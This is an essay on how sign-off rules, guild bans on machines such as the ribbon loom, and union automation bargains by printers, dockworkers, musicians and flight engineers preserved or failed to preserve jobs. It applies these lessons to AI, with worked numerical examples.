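A sign-off rule requires a qualified person to approve work and take responsibility for it, whether a person or a machine produced it. The number of jobs the rule supports equals the amount of work that needs approval divided by the amount one person can responsibly approve.

Ten engineers who each take a 40-hour week to write one report produce ten reports a week. If a model drafts the reports and a careful review takes four hours, one engineer can approve all ten in a week. If clients still want ten reports a week, a rule requiring an engineer's approval preserves one post in ten. If better tools cut the review to two hours, it preserves one in twenty.

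Cheaper reports may attract more clients. Suppose an engineer's week costs $2,000 and used to produce one report. A report now costs $400, of which $200 is for the engineer's review and $200 is for the AI. If the price also falls to a fifth of its old level, and the elasticity of demand for reports is a constant η, clients who used to want ten reports a week will want 10 × 5^η. Each engineer can review ten reports a week, so this work will employ 5^η engineers.

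| Elasticity of demand for reports (η) | Reports a week | Engineers needed (before AI: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 1.43 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 250 | 25 |

All ten keep their jobs only if demand is quite sensitive to price. With an elasticity of 1, clients spend as much on reports as before, but half the money goes to the AI supplier.

The table also overstates what the rule achieves. A firm that fears costly mistakes would employ some reviewers anyway, as Bun's owner did without any law, so the rule adds only the posts firms would otherwise have cut. It also does little for the young applicants who have lost the most so far, because reviewers must already be qualified.

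A professional body could preserve more posts by limiting how many reports one person may approve. With a limit of five a week, ten reports a week would employ two engineers instead of one. The limit is reasonable if a careful review takes eight hours. If it takes four, the limit works like the Sheffield cutlers' rule of one apprentice per master, and clients pay for the extra engineer. The members who set the limit would have an interest in making it too low.

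### Whether someone has to take the blame

Defenders of sign-off rules can reply that accuracy is not enough, because someone has to answer for mistakes. A model cannot compensate a client, hold insurance or lose a licence.

A company can pay compensation and buy insurance without a licensed person's signature, so the threat of professional discipline is a better argument for requiring one. An engineer who could lose the right to practise has a personal reason to refuse to approve a dangerous design, even when the employer would profit from it. This protects the public only if engineers have time to find the danger and can refuse without losing their jobs.

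In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) hypothesise that pay will increasingly depend on a worker's capacity to absorb risk, which they call a "Compliance Premium", but they do not measure it. They used four small language models to score 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. On a scale from 0 to 1, their formula caps automation at 0.3 for activities where a failure could lead to serious litigation and sets it to zero where someone could be injured or killed. Their finding that high-risk occupations resist automation therefore follows partly from the formula.

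More direct evidence comes from 31 experts who rated a sample of the activities. Where the models disagreed most, experts in law, ethics and management rated the average risk at 2.86 out of 5, while the models rated it at 2.51. This suggests that employers may hesitate to automate some work that AI could do. But data scientists, whose mistakes injure people less often, score about 0.70 for automation, so liability may protect few technical workers.

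The number of jobs depends on what the law requires of the person who signs a bridge design or a piece of software. If an industry produces 10,000 reports a year and each engineer works 1,600 hours, writing the reports at 40 hours each takes 250 engineers. If AI writes them, reviewing them carefully at four hours each takes 25. If the law requires only a signature, one engineer could sign them all, with less than ten minutes for each, and would take the blame for mistakes there was no time to find.

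## Whether a guild can keep out a machine used elsewhere

A law that requires an engineer's signature applies only where the state that passed it can enforce it. A firm across the border can act on an unsigned report and may be able to sell the resulting product in the state that requires the signature. Craft guilds had the same problem whenever they persuaded their town to ban a machine and a neighbouring town adopted it. One of the longest disputes of this kind was over the ribbon loom.

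### The ribbon loom

On an ordinary loom, a weaver made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, which the English called the Dutch loom or engine-loom, had a row of shuttles that moved together. Early versions wove four to six ribbons at once and later ones 16 or 20. A boy who knew nothing about weaving could drive some of these looms, so they threatened the value of the weavers' skill as well as the number of jobs.

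The earliest report comes from Danzig. In a book published in 1636, the Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti wrote that a man from the city had seen such a loom there about 50 years before, which would date it to around 1579 or a few years later. He said the council feared the loom would reduce many workers to begging, so it suppressed the machine and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The murder may be a legend, since it rests on one second-hand account.

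Leiden's guilds asked their city to ban the loom in 1604. The city government refused because it worried that the industry would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker, according to *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018). But in the 1620s Leiden's magistrates banned the loom after weavers rioted, and in 1623 the States General, the assembly of the whole Dutch Republic, severely restricted it. The States General's rule also applied in Delft, which may have made restriction less risky for Leiden. The States General renewed the rule twice and relaxed it in 1661.

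London weavers destroyed at least 85 engine-looms belonging to 24 owners in the riots of August 1675, according to the historian Tim Harris, quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. Each owner lost three or four looms on average, so the people who had adopted the machine were probably employers with workshops rather than owners of large factories.

Many German towns sided with the hand weavers. Nuremberg banned the loom in 1664 and Cologne in 1676, and Hamburg's council is said to have had a loom publicly burnt. Weavers and the councils of Augsburg and Cologne then campaigned for a ban throughout Germany. The emperor issued one in 1685 and renewed it in 1719, despite opposition from some merchants.

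Banning the ribbon loom did not keep out ribbons made on it. When the Spanish Netherlands prohibited the loom in 1664, its government complained in the proclamation that people were smuggling in large quantities of goods made on such looms in Vianen and Culemborg, two small lordships to the north. Hand weavers in Antwerp could therefore lose customers to looms that were banned in their own city.

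Basel, in the Swiss Confederation, was outside the emperor's control. Refugees from the Netherlands and France had started a silk-ribbon industry there in the early seventeenth century. The Basel Historical Museum dates the industry's advantage over French competitors to around 1670, when the city's weavers reconstructed a ribbon loom from Haarlem. Cottage weavers in the countryside around Basel operated the looms. The industry's demand for dyes later helped create the city's chemical industry.

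German states gradually dropped their bans on the ribbon loom. In the early eighteenth century, the king of Prussia paid to bring in foreign workers and a loom from Holland. Saxony banned the loom in 1720 but lifted the ban in 1765 because other German states had already lifted theirs. It then offered weavers a premium of 50 rix-dollars for every loom that could make 12 to 15 silk ribbons at once.

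Much less is known about what became of the hand weavers. According to the Dutch proclamation of 1623, the loom had injured or ruined many thousands of them, but this claim was repeated from the argument for restricting it. Weavers who lived under a ban may have kept their work for longer. Saxony's ban lasted 45 years, longer than most weavers' careers, although smuggling and illegal looms must have made it less effective. The new work in Basel's villages went to different people from those who lost work in German towns.

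The same thing happened when steam power reached ribbon-making, long after guilds had lost control of the English trade. In 1831 a crowd burnt down a small English factory built to try steam power, and the project was abandoned. Within a few years, steam factories in Congleton, Leek and Derby were making large quantities of plain ribbon. Coventry manufacturers feared for their trade and formed a company in 1836 to build their own steam factory.

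### Which masters wanted a machine

A machine that threatens one member of a guild may be an opportunity for another. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, compares the owner of an outdated machine with a worker whose skill is outdated. Steam engines reduced the value of water-mill sites in Lancashire, but the mill owners put up little resistance because they could buy steam engines. A weaver of 50 cannot learn a new skill so easily and may earn less for the rest of his life, even though his children will learn the new method without difficulty.

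Mokyr adds that in a market, such a person can refuse to use a machine himself but cannot stop others from using it. People who expect to lose by the machine therefore try to move the decision to a court, a council or a parliament, where they can object. A guild was well suited to this because it already had members, money and legal standing.

Epstein's defence of guilds fits this reasoning. He held that guilds usually accepted tools that saved capital or made skilled work more productive, and resisted mainly those that replaced labour. Poorer masters, who owned little besides their skill, tended to oppose labour-saving machines, while richer ones could afford to adopt them. A guild's position depended on which group controlled it and whether the authorities supported that group. He also thought resistance was stronger in recessions, when displaced workers had fewer other jobs to go to.

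In Italy, the opposition sometimes came from merchants. In the eighteenth century, Venice's master silk dyers wanted to set up a shared firm using a new technology. The silk merchants' guild feared that the dyers would become serious competitors and persuaded the authorities to refuse. In Milan, a merchants' guild stopped an innovation in cotton cloth that the artisans' guilds had no objection to. Some of the blame that historians have placed on craftsmen therefore belongs to the merchants who employed them.

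Ogilvie accepts that guilds let in some innovations but argues that their overall effect was negative, pointing to places where guilds were weak or absent. Desmet and Parente (2013), in *Resistance to Technology Adoption*, cite her account of Leiden's worsted industry, which had no guilds and introduced 180 new types of cloth, along with new mechanical devices, between 1580 and 1797. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Leiden had guilds in other trades, and its council closely regulated textile production through its own bodies, so the industry's success is better evidence against control by producers than against regulation in general.

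The fulling mill, an older machine, shows how hard it can be to choose between the two views. New woollen cloth has to be fulled, or beaten in water until its fibres mat together. Workers used to trample it in troughs, while a fulling mill beat it with heavy hammers lifted by a waterwheel. English clothmakers adopted the mills widely from the thirteenth century, but several towns in the Low Countries that made very fine cloth kept fulling by foot for much longer. Their guilds may have been protecting the fullers' jobs, or the towns may have been protecting the quality of their cloth, since the hammers could damage delicate fabric.

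A guild's treatment of cheaper cloth would help distinguish these motives. Suppose a mill saves 5 per cloth, but the damage lowers the price of a luxury cloth by 8 and a coarse one by only 1. A clothmaker who cared only about profit would send the coarse cloth to the mill and have the luxury cloth fulled by foot. A guild that banned the mill only for luxury cloth could plausibly be defending quality, but one that banned it for both would be making coarse cloth more expensive to keep fullers in work.

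### Why guilds fought machines in some markets and not others

Desmet and Parente use an economic model to explain when guilds form to block machines and when they fail. In the model, an employer who wants a machine has to pay to adopt it and then pay to overcome the workers' resistance. The second expense might be lawyers, guards, severance pay or a move to the countryside.

Suppose a machine costs 10 to adopt and the workers will spend up to 30 to resist it. To win, the employer must be able to spend more than 30. The result depends on how much the employer would gain from the machine.

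| Gain from the machine | Left after paying 10 to adopt it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | The employer does not want the machine, so the workers have nothing to resist |
| 25 | 15 | The employer wants the machine but cannot outspend the workers, who form a guild and block it |
| 60 | 50 | The employer can outspend the workers, the guild breaks up and the machine comes in |

With these numbers, a guild can block the machine only if the gain is between 10 and 40. Desmet and Parente connect the gain to the size of the market. A large market offers more products, so a firm that charges too much loses more customers. Firms then earn less on each item and have to sell more to survive. A larger firm can spread the cost of a machine over more output, which makes the machine more profitable. Guilds should therefore be rare in very small markets, common in medium-sized ones and rare again in very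 large ones.

They test this with records of 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries, using a city's population as a measure of the size of its market. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, cities without guilds averaged about 10,000 inhabitants and cities with guilds slightly more than 35,000. When guilds disappeared, the cities that lost them averaged about 45,000. In a statistical model, the chance of having a guild also rises with population and then falls.

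The rise is more convincing than the fall. The coefficients from one main version put the peak at about 58,000 inhabitants. Few Italian cities were larger, so the evidence for the fall comes from a small number of places. In the yearly data, the fall is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for differences between states or cities. Its significance partly returns when the data are averaged over half-centuries.

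How the guilds ended is a bigger problem. Where the records give a reason, governments abolished 90% of the guilds and the other 10% disbanded voluntarily. In Padua, 32 of 46 guilds disappeared between 1805 and 1807, under Napoleonic rule. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could abolish guilds only because growing markets had already weakened them. This may be true in some states, but a French army could also remove a guild that was still strong. The records also show only whether a city had a guild, not whether that guild ever stopped a machine.

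### Competition between towns

A large market may not be enough to end resistance if the guild controls every firm in it. In the later model, which Desmet, Greif and Parente developed to deal with this case, the guild covers a whole industry in one town, so employers have to compensate all the guild's skilled workers before it will let in a machine.

Suppose a town's residents spend 100 a year on cloth, which pays ten weavers 10 each. With a machine, unskilled workers can make the cloth for a wage of 6. The weavers could also take unskilled work at 6, so each would lose 4, and compensating them all would take 40. Cloth is now cheaper, and residents buy more of it for the same 100. Making it takes 12 workers, whose wages total 72. That leaves 28, which is less than the 40 needed for compensation, even before paying for the machine.

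If the town can also sell cloth worth 75 to people who used to buy from neighbouring towns, its sales rise to 175. It then needs 21 workers, who cost 126, leaving 49. If the machine costs 5, the employers can pay the weavers their 40 and still keep 4. The money comes from the neighbouring towns, whose own weavers lose sales and receive nothing.

Doubling the town's population would not have the same effect in this model, because the town would have twice as much to spend on cloth but also twice as many weavers to compensate. Only trade with other towns brings in enough new money. The result depends on the assumption that people spend a fixed share of their income on cloth. If cheaper cloth led them to spend more on it in total, customers at home could fund some of the compensation.

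Desmet and colleagues measure competition by how far an English town had to go to find as many customers as it had inhabitants. The average distance fell from 93 kilometres in 1400 to 44 in 1700 and 21 in 1800. They then compare 38 English counties at three dates, using records of 4,212 patents from 1620 to 1823. Counties whose towns faced more competition had more patents, after allowing for urban population. The size of the local market made no such difference. But patents show where an invention was registered, and a county with many inventors could still be slow to use their machines. Busy industrial districts may also have attracted both inventors and new towns.

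They also calibrate the model to historical data, setting it so that English guilds begin to block machines on a large scale in 1600. Given the later growth of towns, the model predicts that resistance should end in 1822. If towns had remained as far apart as in 1400, they would have needed an average of about 65,000 inhabitants to end resistance, instead of about 32,000.

The same calculation gives a later date for China. In 1893 its cities had an average of 31,100 inhabitants, but in the model they needed about 38,100 because they were farther apart. Chinese craft guilds resisted machines at that time. When investors planned a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in the 1870s, the cotton-cloth guild resolved that nobody should buy machine-made cloth, and local officials, fearing riots, withheld their support. Guilds began to disappear in the early twentieth century, after railways and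 foreign trade had increased competition.

The date of 1822 is plausible, though Parliament had by then repealed the main laws English craftsmen relied on. But it is only one date, and some of the values behind it are rough. For example, Desmet and colleagues found no evidence of how much time craftsmen spent on tasks other than production, so they assumed 10 to 15%. The model also implies that Chinese guilds should have formed by 1700, but most appeared after 1850, which they attribute to the late arrival of Western machines. The calibration shows that competition between towns could have had an effect of about the right size, but it does not rule out other causes, such as cheap coal or different political institutions.

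### The English cloth finishers

English cloth finishers faced pressure both from rival districts and from a state that stopped enforcing the law. Shearers, known in Yorkshire as croppers, brushed up the surface of woollen cloth with prickly teasel heads and cut it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill did the brushing with a rotating drum, and the shearing frame later mechanised the cutting. Desmet and colleagues call the shearers' organisations guilds, but most shearers worked for wages, so their organisations were closer to craft unions.

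The shearers could appeal to old laws. A statute from the reign of Edward VI banned gig mills, although manufacturers denied that it covered their machines. Another Tudor law limited the number of looms a clothier could own outside the towns, and the apprenticeship law of 1563 required seven years' training. Workers petitioned Parliament and went to court to have these laws enforced. For a long time judges and politicians were often sympathetic, because they regarded employment as a public good.

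In the West of England, shearers in Wiltshire and Somerset kept the gig mill from spreading for nearly two decades through lawsuits, strikes and violence. Gloucestershire shearers were less willing to use violence and had already used the machine on fine cloth. Mill owners there began to use it on rough cloth in 1794. Resistance in Wiltshire and Somerset remained strong, but the shearers eventually gave up because their employers were losing business to Gloucestershire's cheaper mills.

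The West of England lost its leading position in woollen cloth to the West Riding of Yorkshire. Desmet and Parente attribute much of this to resistance to machines, since the West Riding had no organised guilds to block them. A ban can therefore eliminate the jobs it was meant to save. If customers can buy elsewhere, the local employer loses the order and has no work to give, by hand or by machine.

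Parliament rejected separate requests from cotton spinners, wool combers and shearers to stop new machinery. It suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. In 1813 it repealed the clauses of the 1563 law that let magistrates set wages, and in 1814 it repealed the clauses requiring an apprenticeship. Cloth finishers could no longer argue that an employer who installed a gig mill or hired an untrained man was breaking the law.

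Attacks on machines grew as the legal route closed. The Luddites, named after an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. In 1812 Yorkshire croppers attacked mills that used shearing frames. The government made machine-breaking punishable by death, and 17 men were hanged after trials at York in January 1813. According to VoxEU, the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites.

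Besides the loss of legal protection, expensive food, falling wages and wartime restrictions that cut off trade with France also contributed. Desmet and colleagues see the loss of trade as support for their theory, since employers with fewer foreign customers had less to gain from machines and less money to buy off resistance. They find the opposite pattern in the West of England, where resistance to a wool-preparing machine ended in 1795 after a boom in trade. But displaced workers can also find other jobs more easily in a boom, which would reduce resistance even without compensation.

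### Why governments stopped helping

Ogilvie's evidence shows that rulers had supported guilds in return for money and other services. By the late eighteenth century, many rulers had turned against guilds. One explanation, argued by Mokyr and other historians, is that Enlightenment thinkers persuaded governments that new technology could make a whole country richer, and that one person's gain from a machine need not be another's loss.

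Desmet and Parente give more weight to money. As markets grew, manufacturers who wanted machines became richer and gained political influence. The cost of blocking a machine also grew, because more customers were paying the higher price. In their simulations, a government that wants to make the average household better off will impose a new technology before individual firms are strong enough to defeat the guilds. This would explain why governments abolished so many guilds by decree.

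The two explanations are compatible, and neither covers every case. Saxony's stated reasons in 1765 had more to do with its neighbours than with philosophy. A government that knows its neighbours use a machine has to weigh the workers it would protect by banning it against the trade it would lose. Leiden's council did this in 1604, before the Enlightenment.

Governments could also reduce workers' need to resist machines. English parishes had to support their poor out of local taxes, and Desmet and colleagues think this safety net for displaced workers reduced opposition to machines. Chinese workers had less protection, because state granaries were meant for bad harvests and clan charities helped only clan members. But parish relief was meagre and did not prevent the Luddite attacks. Mokyr observes that direct compensation has been rare because it is hard to identify the losers and measure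 their losses.

### Applying the test to AI

These cases suggest that a rule reserving work for people is effective only if the body behind it has enough jurisdiction to stop customers from getting the work done by machine elsewhere, or can stop the finished product at the border or at the point of use.

AI is harder to keep out than a loom. The Basel museum's ribbon loom is two metres high and 2.4 metres wide. A magistrate could find a machine that size, and a crowd could burn it. Many AI systems run in distant data centres, and customers use them over the internet. A government can order a supplier on its own territory to refuse certain work, but a foreign supplier may ignore the order. The government could then try to block the service or payments for it.

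Other models can be downloaded. A company can run a copy on its own computers without any further contact with the developer. To enforce a ban, officials would have to inspect those computers or rely on employees to report their employer. A later ban on distributing the model would not remove copies companies already had.

A country that kept AI out of its own offices would still face a problem like that of the smuggled ribbons. A firm could order a translation or a computer program from abroad, much as companies already offshore software work, and the file it received might not show how much of the work a person had done.

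Suppose a local professional charges 100 for a report, a foreign supplier using AI charges 30, and the law fines customers 200 for using the foreign report. If inspectors catch one customer in ten, the expected fine is 20 and the customer still saves 50 on average. Inspectors would have to catch more than 35% of customers to make the foreign report more expensive on average. A planning office that refuses every building application without a local engineer's signature catches everyone, because customers need its permission to build.

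The most useful distinction is therefore between work that someone has to do in a particular place and work that a supplier can deliver from anywhere. The same distinction existed in guild towns. In the Flemish town of Oudenaarde in 1541, tailors, shoemakers and bakers served local customers under strict guild rules, and their masters usually had one or two apprentices. Master tapestry makers, who sold abroad, employed about 30 apprentices and journeymen on average. Desmet and Parente use this contrast to argue that outside competition made guild limits harder to maintain.

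| Work | Where it can be done | What a local rule can control |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a boiler | In the customer's building | Who does the repair and, with inspections, how |
| Designing a local bridge | Anywhere, but the bridge needs local approval | Who must approve the design, but hardly who or what drafts it |
| Reading a patient's scan | Anywhere with a connection, though treatment is local | Whose reading a local hospital may act on |
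| Translating a private company's manual | Anywhere | Very little, unless the state monitors the customer |

In the bridge and scan examples, a state can control the use of the work even if it cannot control its production. It can therefore require a local engineer to approve a design that an AI system drafted on another continent. But such a sign-off rule may preserve few jobs, as in the earlier example of the ten engineers.

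Machines can also take over some of the work that has to be done locally. A rule can reserve boiler repairs for qualified fitters, but AI may still diagnose the fault and order the part, leaving less for the fitter to do. The repair itself cannot be done remotely from another jurisdiction. If robots become able to do it on site, the local authority can still detect them and decide whether to allow them.

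A rule that covered more places would protect remote workers better, just as the States General's rule gave more protection by covering Delft as well as Leiden. For work delivered over the internet, the rule would have to cover almost every country able to supply that work. But each country would have a reason to stay out, and would profit most from doing so when all the others had joined. If nine countries in ten reserved a kind of work for people, the tenth could use AI to undersell them all. Basel was in a similar position while the emperor's ban was in force across the border.

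Delay could still help workers, as it may have helped Saxony's hand weavers. But a delay of 20 or 45 years depended on how slowly people built looms, trained operators and opened new trade routes. A foreign supplier of reports needs only an internet connection and an AI system that is already for sale. Unless customers have to bring the work to a local authority, a ban on remote work is likely to cause a much shorter delay than the bans on the ribbon loom did.

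Workers who bargain with employers face the same limit, because a contract does not bind the employer's foreign competitors. VoxEU gives the example of American iron-ore mining in the 1980s, where unions had helped set rules for how their members worked. When Brazilian exporters took a larger share of the market, the unions gave up some of those rules and productivity rose.

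## What craft unions obtained when machines took their work

Foreign competition had weakened the iron-ore unions by the time they gave up their work rules. Other craft unions traded such rules away earlier, while employers still needed their consent. Employers could then use the machines, and members received money, a promise of work or time to leave gradually. Printers and dockworkers made such bargains, and musicians made record companies pay for work that recordings had replaced. Flight crews relied more on regulators, asking them to stop airlines from reducing the number of people in the cockpit.

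### Printers and two typesetting machines

Until the late nineteenth century, compositors set newspapers by hand, one letter at a time. In the 1880s Ottmar Mergenthaler invented the Linotype, a keyboard-operated machine that cast a whole line of type at once. Newspapers rushed to buy it and boasted about it to their readers, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

The International Typographical Union (ITU) had claimed exclusive jurisdiction over every branch of printing since 1852. It claimed the Linotype for its members rather than trying to keep the machine out, and resolved in 1890 that typesetting machines were profitable only if highly skilled people ran them. *Defending "The Art Preservative"*, an essay on the printing unions between 1850 and 1914, describes the machine's arrival as a crisis for men's dominance of typesetting and concludes that the ITU defended its members' status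 effectively. The union therefore also preserved men's hold on the trade.

The union was also lucky. According to the American Postal Workers Union (APWU 2003), the Linotype increased the number of jobs because faster typesetting let newspapers print more pages. Daily newspapers kept employing Linotype operators and compositors for nearly a century.

Members who refused a new machine could do worse. Solidarity's *Recalling the ITU*, a printer's memoir, describes Linotype operators at a newspaper called the Tribune who would not switch to typesetting machines driven by punched tape. The newspaper then won the right to hire trainees off the street to run the machines, and the printer was one of those trainees.

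In New York, the ITU's Local 6 had enough control to veto automation for years. Even the foremen belonged to the union, and workers got jobs by seniority, according to Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York*. After a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963, publishers accepted strict limits on typesetting tape, promised not to lay anyone off because of it and agreed to share the savings. When the New York Post later tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages. The Post gave up the computer, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

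This veto weakened once newspapers could publish without their printers. During a dispute in 1974, managers at the Daily News produced the paper themselves and, according to History of Information, could print two million copies a day.

Local 6 settled with the News and the New York Times that July. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that the contract covered 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. Each received a job for life. The contract ran for 11 years and gave the publishers an unlimited right to automate. They could also ignore seniority when assigning or retraining printers, drop old work rules and shrink the workforce by not replacing people who left. To speed up departures, they offered $2,500 to anyone who retired, and they gave every printer six months of paid leave. Members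 approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

The Times last set an issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978. Within a few years, Freeman writes, the composing rooms had become "ghost towns". The ITU survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. Automation also made it easier to publish during a strike, and two decades after the settlement the News and the Post used this to attack their remaining unions.

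Other newspaper workers made similar bargains. In 1978 the Times and the News agreed in principle to guarantee the jobs of "regular" pressmen in return for the right to shrink the workforce, according to The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978). In Detroit, newspapers later offered to buy out printers who still had lifetime guarantees. About 90 were eligible for a lump sum of $70,000, which they could refuse, according to CWA, the union that had absorbed the ITU.

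### Dockworkers and the container

Longshoremen used to load loose sacks and crates onto ships in slings. On the American Pacific coast, their union's rules limited the weight of a sling load, required men to handle some cargo more than once and set the size of each work gang. These rules preserved work but also made machines a less worthwhile investment for employers.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. The longshoremen's union kept a minimum gang for ordinary cargo and a ban on "speed up", or overloading individual workers. Longshoremen also kept the work of sorting, stacking and moving cargo on the dock, although employers could decide that a task no longer needed doing.

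In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. Part of the fund guaranteed members a certain number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, and payments would shrink if the money ran short. The rest of the fund paid for other benefits, and the plan allowed for early compulsory retirement. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

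The guarantee covered "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition", so it left out men without full registration and everyone hired later. Employers could also let the number of protected jobs fall as members retired or died.

For several years members hardly needed the guarantee of 35 hours a week, because the Vietnam War helped keep the ports busy. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966. The union voted to pay $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next contract dropped the guarantee shortly before members needed it.

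Cranes could move shipping containers between ships and lorries without anyone unpacking them, so the work soon fell sharply. In 1971 about 15,000 Pacific longshoremen began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in all. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, a chronology by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that they won a new guarantee of 36 hours a week for fully registered men and 18 for a less protected second class. The employers capped their liability for it at $5.2 million a year.

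The 1972 settlement also included a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked near the ports. Freight companies that used members of another union complained, and within months a federal judge ruled the tax illegal. The following year's contract allowed employers to reduce the registered workforce only by attrition, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, took part in the 1960 negotiations. In a book he completed in 1979, he called the longshoremen's setback "only temporary" and said they had accepted the machines partly because the work became easier, according to Air Freight News. That is a fair judgment for the men who stayed, but it leaves out the people who would otherwise have joined them.

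The port of New York shows how many jobs could disappear. In 1964 a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), accepted smaller gangs in return for 1,600 hours of guaranteed pay a year, which employers financed with a charge on cargo. More than 35,000 men had registered for dock work in 1954. Freeman reports that by 1989 some 8,000 men moved 50% more goods. Each man therefore moved about six and a half times as much, so trade would have had to grow by about the same factor to keep everyone employed. A campaign to remove casual workers, which began before containers arrived, explains part of the fall in the number of workers.

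### The 2025 dock contract

The ILA won limits on automation as well as money in its latest contract for the East and Gulf coasts. The *Master Contract*, which the union signed with USMX, the employers' alliance, in March 2025, runs until 30 September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", and also bans remote operation of the cranes that load and unload ships.

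The rules are looser for the yard cranes that stack containers on land. New ones may be remotely operated, but a terminal must have at least one operator per crane whenever it is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If one person could safely run three of these cranes by video, a terminal with 12 would need only four operators, but the contract would still require 12. When the terminal is serving only ships, the number depends on local bargaining. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

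An employer that wants to introduce other new technology has to notify the union and negotiate for up to 120 days. If the two sides disagree, the matter goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. An employer that breaks the rules may have to pay $10,000 a day. The union therefore cannot veto partial automation, but it can delay it and bargain over staffing.

Nearly 99% of voting members approved the deal, according to Fortune (2025). Top hourly pay rises from $39 to $63 over six years. New workers initially pay for the deal through lower wages, starting at $27 or $30 an hour depending on when they join, but they can reach the top rate after four years if they work enough hours.

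Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that semi-automated cranes need fewer people than conventional ones. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The occupation should survive until 2030, but it may shrink. Like the film and television unions' contracts on AI, the longshore contract protects members only until it expires.

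Pacific employers have more freedom to automate. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) says that later contracts that allow automation continue the tradition of the 1960 agreement. S&P Global reports that the ILA's president showed other dock unions a video in which the ILA blamed automation for the loss of about 600 jobs at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. That figure is the union's own estimate in a dispute with the terminal operator's parent company.

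### Musicians and the record levy

Musicians had a different problem, because some of them made the recordings that replaced the others. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, contrasted musicians with icemen, who had not built the refrigerators that put them out of work. A band could record a song once, and radio stations and bars with jukeboxes could then play it for years without hiring musicians.

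Petrillo first proposed labelling some records for home use only, but a court ruled in 1940 that musicians' rights in a recording ended when the record was sold. He therefore turned to the record companies. His union's members stopped recording on 1 August 1942, and the ban lasted until 11 November 1944, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. The union had about 136,000 members at the time, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022).

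Mars (2016), in *The Silence Was Deafening*, explains why the companies gave in. They had stockpiled recordings before the ban, but Decca had too few to last and agreed to pay the union a royalty. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until they began to lose sales to companies that had settled. The government failed to end the ban, and Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's request to send the musicians back to work.

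More than 600 companies eventually paid into the fund. The fees started at a quarter of a cent a record, according to the Motion Picture Herald (1944). The fund collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians, many of them for playing free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. That comes to about $100 per musician paid over the fund's life, or $33 per union member.

A levy this small could not bring back the lost engagements, because it hardly changed the price of a record. Suppose a radio station could hire a band for $100 an evening or buy 40 records for 50 cents each. The records would cost $20 in total, or 40 cents an evening if the station played them on 50 evenings. A levy of one cent a record would add less than a cent an evening. To make records as expensive as the band, the levy would have to be about $124 a record. Few people would buy records for their homes at that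 price, so the levy would eliminate most of the sales that funded it.

Record sales limited how many other performances the fund could pay for, and a station that had replaced its band still had no reason to rehire it. A fee for each record a station played would have affected that choice more directly, but the union had no right to one under the 1940 ruling.

The ban also helped some members at the expense of others. According to WorldHistory.us, a study of recorded music that Petrillo had commissioned in 1941 found that record companies paid union members millions of dollars and that a strike would not solve the problems records caused. Members who made records lost income during the ban, while many who had lost live work gained only an occasional concert. Mars, who calls the strike a success, adds that the lack of new instrumental records helped singers overtake the big bands in popularity.

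In 1947 Congress made it a crime for a union to collect money from employers for work that nobody had done or would do, so the union had to close its fund. A second recording ban the next year led to a new fund, which employers and the union ran jointly and which still pays for free concerts. The levy has outlasted many job guarantees, perhaps because it costs record companies little and does not restrict the technology.

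### Flight engineers and the third seat

Flight engineers once watched the engines and fuel on large airliners while two pilots flew. From 1948 a federal rule required an engineer on any American transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes). The first jet airliners therefore had three people in the cockpit.

Flight engineers faced competition from pilots before instruments and computers made their work unnecessary. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) lists the main events of the dispute. In 1961 a federal board settled one airline's dispute over the third seat in favour of the pilots, which led to strikes or other action elsewhere. In 1965 the regulator stopped using an aircraft's weight to decide the size of its crew and began to consider the crew's workload. Two years later it approved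 the Boeing 737 for a crew of two.

Pilots' unions then tried to keep by contract the third crew member that the law no longer required. In 1970 arbitrators required United Airlines to fly its 737s with three crew members for the length of the next contract, and several other airlines followed. Frontier's pilots gave up the third position in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 to keep theirs and gave it up two years later. By 1981 only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. The contracts had preserved some jobs for over a decade, but they did not lead manufacturers to design new aircraft for three.

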